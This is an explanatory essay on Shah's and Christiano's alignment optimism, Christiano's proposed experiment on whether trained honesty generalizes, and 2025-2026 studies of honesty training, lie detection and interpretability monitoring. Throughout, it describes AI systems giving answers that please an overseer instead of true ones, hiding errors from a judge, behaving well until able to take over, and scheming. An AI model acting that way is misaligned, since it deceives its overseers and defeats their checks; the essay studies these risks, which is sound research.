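Shah expects ordinary research to go a long way toward solving alignment. He thinks researchers will notice and fix problems in weaker AI systems before the systems become dangerous, so a method doesn't have to survive every failure that someone can imagine in advance. The method still has to work in situations that nobody could test. In 2021, Christiano proposed experiments to find out whether training for honesty works in such situations.

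### Shah's grounds for optimism

In 2019, the research group AI Impacts interviewed four researchers, including Shah and Christiano, who were optimistic that people would solve AI safety "by default". Shah summarized the conversations in issue 80 of his newsletter, in January 2020. He gave about a 90% chance that AI would not cause an existential catastrophe, even if longtermists (people who give great weight to the far future) did nothing more to prevent one.

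Shah was optimistic mostly because he expected warning signs that machine learning researchers wouldn't ignore, and because he didn't find the arguments for AI risk conclusive. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, he said that if AI improves gradually, it will probably fail in smaller ways before it fails in ways that cause extinction. People would presumably learn from a smaller failure "and not just hack around it". He knew that others would dispute that people would learn this way, and he couldn't say why their intuitions differed from his. One reader of the newsletter disagreed with him, arguing that machine learning has a strong culture of applying random fixes until something seems to work.

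Shah also had more specific reasons, though he said they contributed little. The classic arguments are about an AI that has an objective and a model of the world, but systems trained by reinforcement learning looked to him like a loose collection of heuristics that correlate with high reward. He guessed that an AI ten times as intelligent as people would probably still use concepts that people can understand. That would make it easier to oversee, and people could then give it the problem of aligning much stronger AI. He also thought racing was a bad choice for developers, because going slightly faster gains them a little more influence but makes extinction a little more likely.

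Much of this depends on gradual progress. Shah put the chance of doom at 70% if AI capabilities jumped suddenly, though he was far less sure of this number than of his others. If both figures hold, he can't have given a sudden jump more than about a 14% chance, because 70% of 14% already accounts for the full 10% chance he gave to catastrophe.

In the same issue, Christiano estimated that AI risk reduces the expected value of the future by roughly 10%, and that concerted work could bring this down to 5%. A 10% reduction in expected value is not the same as a 10% chance of catastrophe. He argued in part that few things can be this harmful, or the future would have no expected value left. Suppose half of all possible worlds are safe, and the other half face 100 separate dangers that each destroy a tenth of what remains. A dangerous world keeps 0.9¹⁰⁰ of its value, or about 0.003%, so nearly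 all the expected value is in the safe worlds, but the chance of living in a dangerous one is still 50%. One reader compared this to falling from a 90-story building, where most of the expected value is in the unlikely case that there is a net.

Adam Gleave, another of the four, saw about a 10% chance that the problem is so hard that any design without a mathematical basis is unsafe, which is a caricature of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's position. Shah broadly agreed with Gleave's reasoning.

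Shah was less hopeful than Christiano about theory. He agreed that people usually solve a clean algorithmic problem within ten years or prove it impossible. But he didn't think AI risk was a clean problem, because nobody can state it formally without intuitive ideas such as "trying to do something". He thought it might take longer.

Christiano expected evidence from more powerful systems to do the most to change his mind. One example would be an AI that behaves well until it sees a chance to turn on its developers, and then does so without causing a catastrophe. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he also mentioned seeing whether AIs become deceptive and how they respond to simple oversight.

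### Reasoning that carries over to new questions

Later in 2020, Shah gave his opinion of Christiano's essay on inaccessible information, meaning facts that a model may know but humans can't check. Christiano had pointed out that an AI needs access to particular facts, such as what people actually experience, to help people flourish, whereas it can plan to gain power using whatever facts it has.

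Training sometimes carries over to facts that people haven't checked. For example, a system that has learned to predict what happens in a day might also predict what happens in a month, and Christiano would then count the longer predictions as accessible. Shah often thought of alignment as approximating what a human would say after thinking for a long time, which assumes that human reasoning carries over similarly. Someone who reasons well for an hour can start the next hour from those conclusions, and so on for years.

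Shah thought it reasonably likely that AI reasoning would have this property too. An AI could then reach sound conclusions about questions it wasn't trained on, and the argument for risk would apply mainly because the AI might use those conclusions to pursue a goal people don't share. This brings the problem back to intent alignment, which means getting an AI to try to do what people want.

If Shah is right, an AI is less likely to be confused by unfamiliar questions, but that doesn't show it will answer them honestly, because it could work out the right answer and give a different one.

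### Why honesty might not generalize

Optimism about generalization is the expectation that a model trained to answer honestly where humans can check will also answer honestly where they can't. In *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, Christiano (2021) imagined training an AI to make money and to answer questions about the world. If the AI buys a stock because it inferred a coming merger from a month of talks between executives, its owner wants to hear about both the merger and the talks. The training data includes only questions that people can answer reliably.

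The AI might learn to report what it knows, which Christiano called the intended policy. Or it might learn to predict what a human would say. This is a case of what he called the instrumental policy, which gives good answers only because they score well. The two policies are close to the direct translator and the human simulator in ARC's later diamond example, and as in that example, errors in the training answers favor the policy that predicts people. Christiano worried that this policy might also be easier to learn, since an AI that already predicts people for its main task can reuse that computation.

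After seven years of conversations with machine learning researchers, Christiano had the impression that a large fraction of the optimists were counting on the intended policy. But many alignment researchers were very skeptical of the whole project. He differed from these skeptics mainly in method, because he wanted to find the simplest hard case before concluding that the problem was hard.

One remedy Christiano considered uses two ways of labeling answers, a simple one and a more thorough one that catches some of the simple one's errors. Developers train a model on simple labels they are confident in, then test it on harder questions where the two methods disagree. A model that has only learned to predict the simple labels will fail this test, and developers start from scratch whenever a model fails. But if one training run in 50 produced an honest model, developers would need 50 full runs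 on average to get one, so Christiano looked for a version that required less training.

In issue 158 of the newsletter, in July 2021, Shah summarized this work and the experiment Christiano proposed to test the optimistic view. He gave no opinion on either, which is weak evidence about whether he agreed.

### The French-language experiment

In *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* (2021), Christiano suggested using a language model that had learned to predict both English and French text. Such a model learns a lot about what French sentences mean, and it can answer in English. The experimenters act as if they know no French but can look up grammar in a textbook and words in a dictionary. They train the model to answer questions about grammar and literal meaning, then ask it a kind of question they never trained it to answer, such as whether the speaker seems angry or sad.

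The model must already have some information about tone, since it uses tone to predict the next word. The experiment tests whether its answers reflect that information, and bilingual speakers can grade them. Christiano thought the fairest comparison was between two models answering questions in the same category, one trained on that category and one not.

He guessed that this version would fail. He was more hopeful if the experimenters also trained the model to give plausible answers about tone. Someone who speaks no French can tell that "en colère means 'angry'" is the wrong kind of answer to a question about the author's mood. They can also check whether answers about tone fit the literal meaning of a sentence, or whether the model describes the same phrase consistently in different contexts. The full design looks like this:

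| | Grammar | Literal meaning | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the knowledge to predict text | Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Gives plausible answers | Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Gives accurate answers | Trained | Trained | Tested |

A model that passes all the training either tells the truth about tone or invents convincing answers. Christiano hoped that telling the truth everywhere might be easiest to learn, since the model already has to do it in the other two columns.

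He wanted only three to five categories, although models usually generalize better from thousands. The situation he cared about has only a few big steps. Training can cover questions people can answer quickly, ones that take careful thought, and ones people get right only after very thorough analysis, but not the final step, to questions people never get right.

Christiano put the chance of a strong positive result at about 50%. If honesty carried over, he thought pessimists should eventually "start lightening up". A model that learned to invent convincing answers would seriously challenge the most optimistic views and might persuade some machine learning researchers. He didn't expect models of that time, such as GPT-3, to learn the instrumental policy, so a failure would probably have more mundane causes, which researchers could start to study.

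A positive result would also have a weakness, because a language model's training text includes honest explanations of French but can't include explanations of things no human knows. Christiano therefore suggested repeating the experiment with a model that plays a game such as Go or StarCraft and has to explain what is going on.

One commenter thought the numbers might be hard to interpret. Suppose a model trained on correct answers about tone gives coherent but wrong answers 10% of the time, and one trained only for coherence does so 17% of the time. Training on correct answers also teaches a model more about tone and what people mean by the word, so the seven-point gap might not be evidence of dishonesty. Christiano said he would tentatively call this a negative result, but he wanted to see what the wrong answers looked like and how the gap changed with larger models.

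Jonathan Uesato, who debated the proposal with Christiano in the comments, put the chance of a negative result above 80%. He expected training for plausibility to make answers much more plausible but only somewhat more accurate, which might hide the problem. Christiano replied that each new check removes some false ways of answering, until perhaps only a few isolated possibilities remain and the truth is the easiest of them to learn. Uesato thought many partly inaccurate policies would still pass the checks.

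Shah and Christiano agreed that a negative result would still leave another reason for optimism. Developers might use AI to help people check answers to hard questions, as in iterated amplification, and so depend less on honesty carrying over to questions nobody can check. Christiano usually thought about alignment this way, but he believed it would not be enough in some cases.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

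More recent studies have trained models to be honest about their own behavior. ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* describes how OpenAI researchers trained GPT-5 to admit when it had violated its safety policy. The model spent three-quarters of its training on ordinary tasks. In the rest, it performed a task and then reported whether it had complied with the policy, and a separate language model judged the report. GPT-5 earned reward for an accurate report even if it admitted a violation.

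This removes one reason for a model to hide its errors and keeps the training that makes it good at its tasks. But the judge can reward accuracy only if it can tell what happened. If the judge misses a violation, it will reward a false denial and penalize a true confession. A model that learns Christiano's instrumental policy, which is to predict what the judge will notice, would therefore score best.

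Anthropic researchers measured honesty in five settings where models make statements they believe to be false. According to a summary of *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models* (2025), general training for honesty raised the models' honesty rate from 27% to 65%. The researchers also asked models separately whether their own statements were lies. Given a random lie and a random honest statement, this method rated the lie as more suspicious 82% to 88% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

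The result gives some support to optimism about generalization, because fairly general training made a large difference and the models could often recognize their own lies. But the models were still well short of full honesty, and Christiano's most ambitious aim was a model whose answers reflect everything it knows. The researchers could also measure honesty because they had settings where they knew what the models believed, which nobody will know for the questions Christiano was most worried about.

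In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) tested how well training carries over to different situations, using older versions of Anthropic's model Claude. After they trained a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, its own misbehavior on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training on stories about AIs behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, in which Anthropic explains how Claude should act and why. Training a model directly on cases like those in the test improved its test score but not its results on separate audits. So some training carries over to quite different situations, but a good test score can also come from training that carries over badly.

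Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, has a less favorable overall impression. In a December 2026 update on the team's priorities, Jack Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts.

Researchers could depend less on a model's answers if they could read its knowledge from its internal activity. Early methods were said to find a direction in this activity that represents truth, but *New paper shows truthfulness & instruction-following don't generalize by default* found that these methods often fail in new situations. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes a newer approach in which researchers train models to answer questions about their own internal activity, then test them in settings very unlike those used in training. Lindsey's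 update reports that translating internal activity into text is proving tractable and that Anthropic already uses such tools to monitor its models, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a main safeguard.

Some doubts would remain even if a model passed every test. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is misaligned and will behave well until it has enough power to succeed. If it would pass 10,000 tests whether or not it is aligned, passing them leaves that chance at 10%. Only a test on which an aligned model and a misaligned one would behave differently can change the probability.

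The evaluation group METR ran into a similar limit in October 2026, when it reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophe as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of their alignment training or Anthropic's safeguards. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and it wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

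### Shah's current position

Shah is still optimistic, though he doesn't base this on how well current models behave. In an interview Wiblin recorded for the 80,000 Hours podcast in December 2025, Shah said that the success of alignment methods so far isn't much evidence about future systems. He first became worried about AI because people may not be able to follow superhuman models' arguments or monitor reasoning that has become alien, and current models don't yet pose these problems.

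Shah said he had seen no compelling argument that catastrophic misalignment happens by default, only arguments that make it plausible. One is that developers may accidentally train models to deceive them, which he agreed could easily happen. But he expected reinforcement learning to use tasks that last a week or a month at most, so a model would probably learn to cheat for a high score over that period. It would need much longer-term goals to want to take over the world. Shah said that short-term deception might still develop into long-term deception, and that he knew of no argument that rules this out.

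He also discounted many reported cases of models scheming. Some looked to him like role-play of an incompetent evil AI from science fiction. In others, a model protected arguably good values, such as refusing to help with harmful requests.

Shah still expects to see many of the problems in advance, as he did in 2020. He added that at some point AI will become strong enough to take over, and that safety methods have to keep working through that change. An AI that knows when the change comes could wait for it. Shah thinks researchers can prepare by working now on the underlying difficulties, such as how to oversee AI and interpret what it is doing.

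In the interview quoted in *Rohin Shah on AGI Safety*, Shah said that his team usually plans between three months and five years ahead and doesn't try to forecast every problem that AI development will bring. He is also wary of firm promises from AI companies, because the best thing to do can change. For example, two or three years earlier, people liked the idea of adding alignment research to models' training data so that the models could help with it. Many now want to filter it out, partly because it could teach a misaligned model how to evade safety measures. Shah would rather have outside evaluators study the companies in detail and publish what they find.

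This approach requires enough time to notice and fix problems before AI becomes much more capable, and some researchers now expect to have little time. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organization Resolution, told Reed in June 2026 that full superintelligence could arrive within two to three years. He thought the companies' alignment plans might work, but saw no compelling evidence that they would keep working once AI surpasses human level. Christiano argued in his November 2026 lectures, released as a podcast by 80,000 Hours, that AI capabilities will probably improve much faster in 2027 and 2028 as AI automates AI research.
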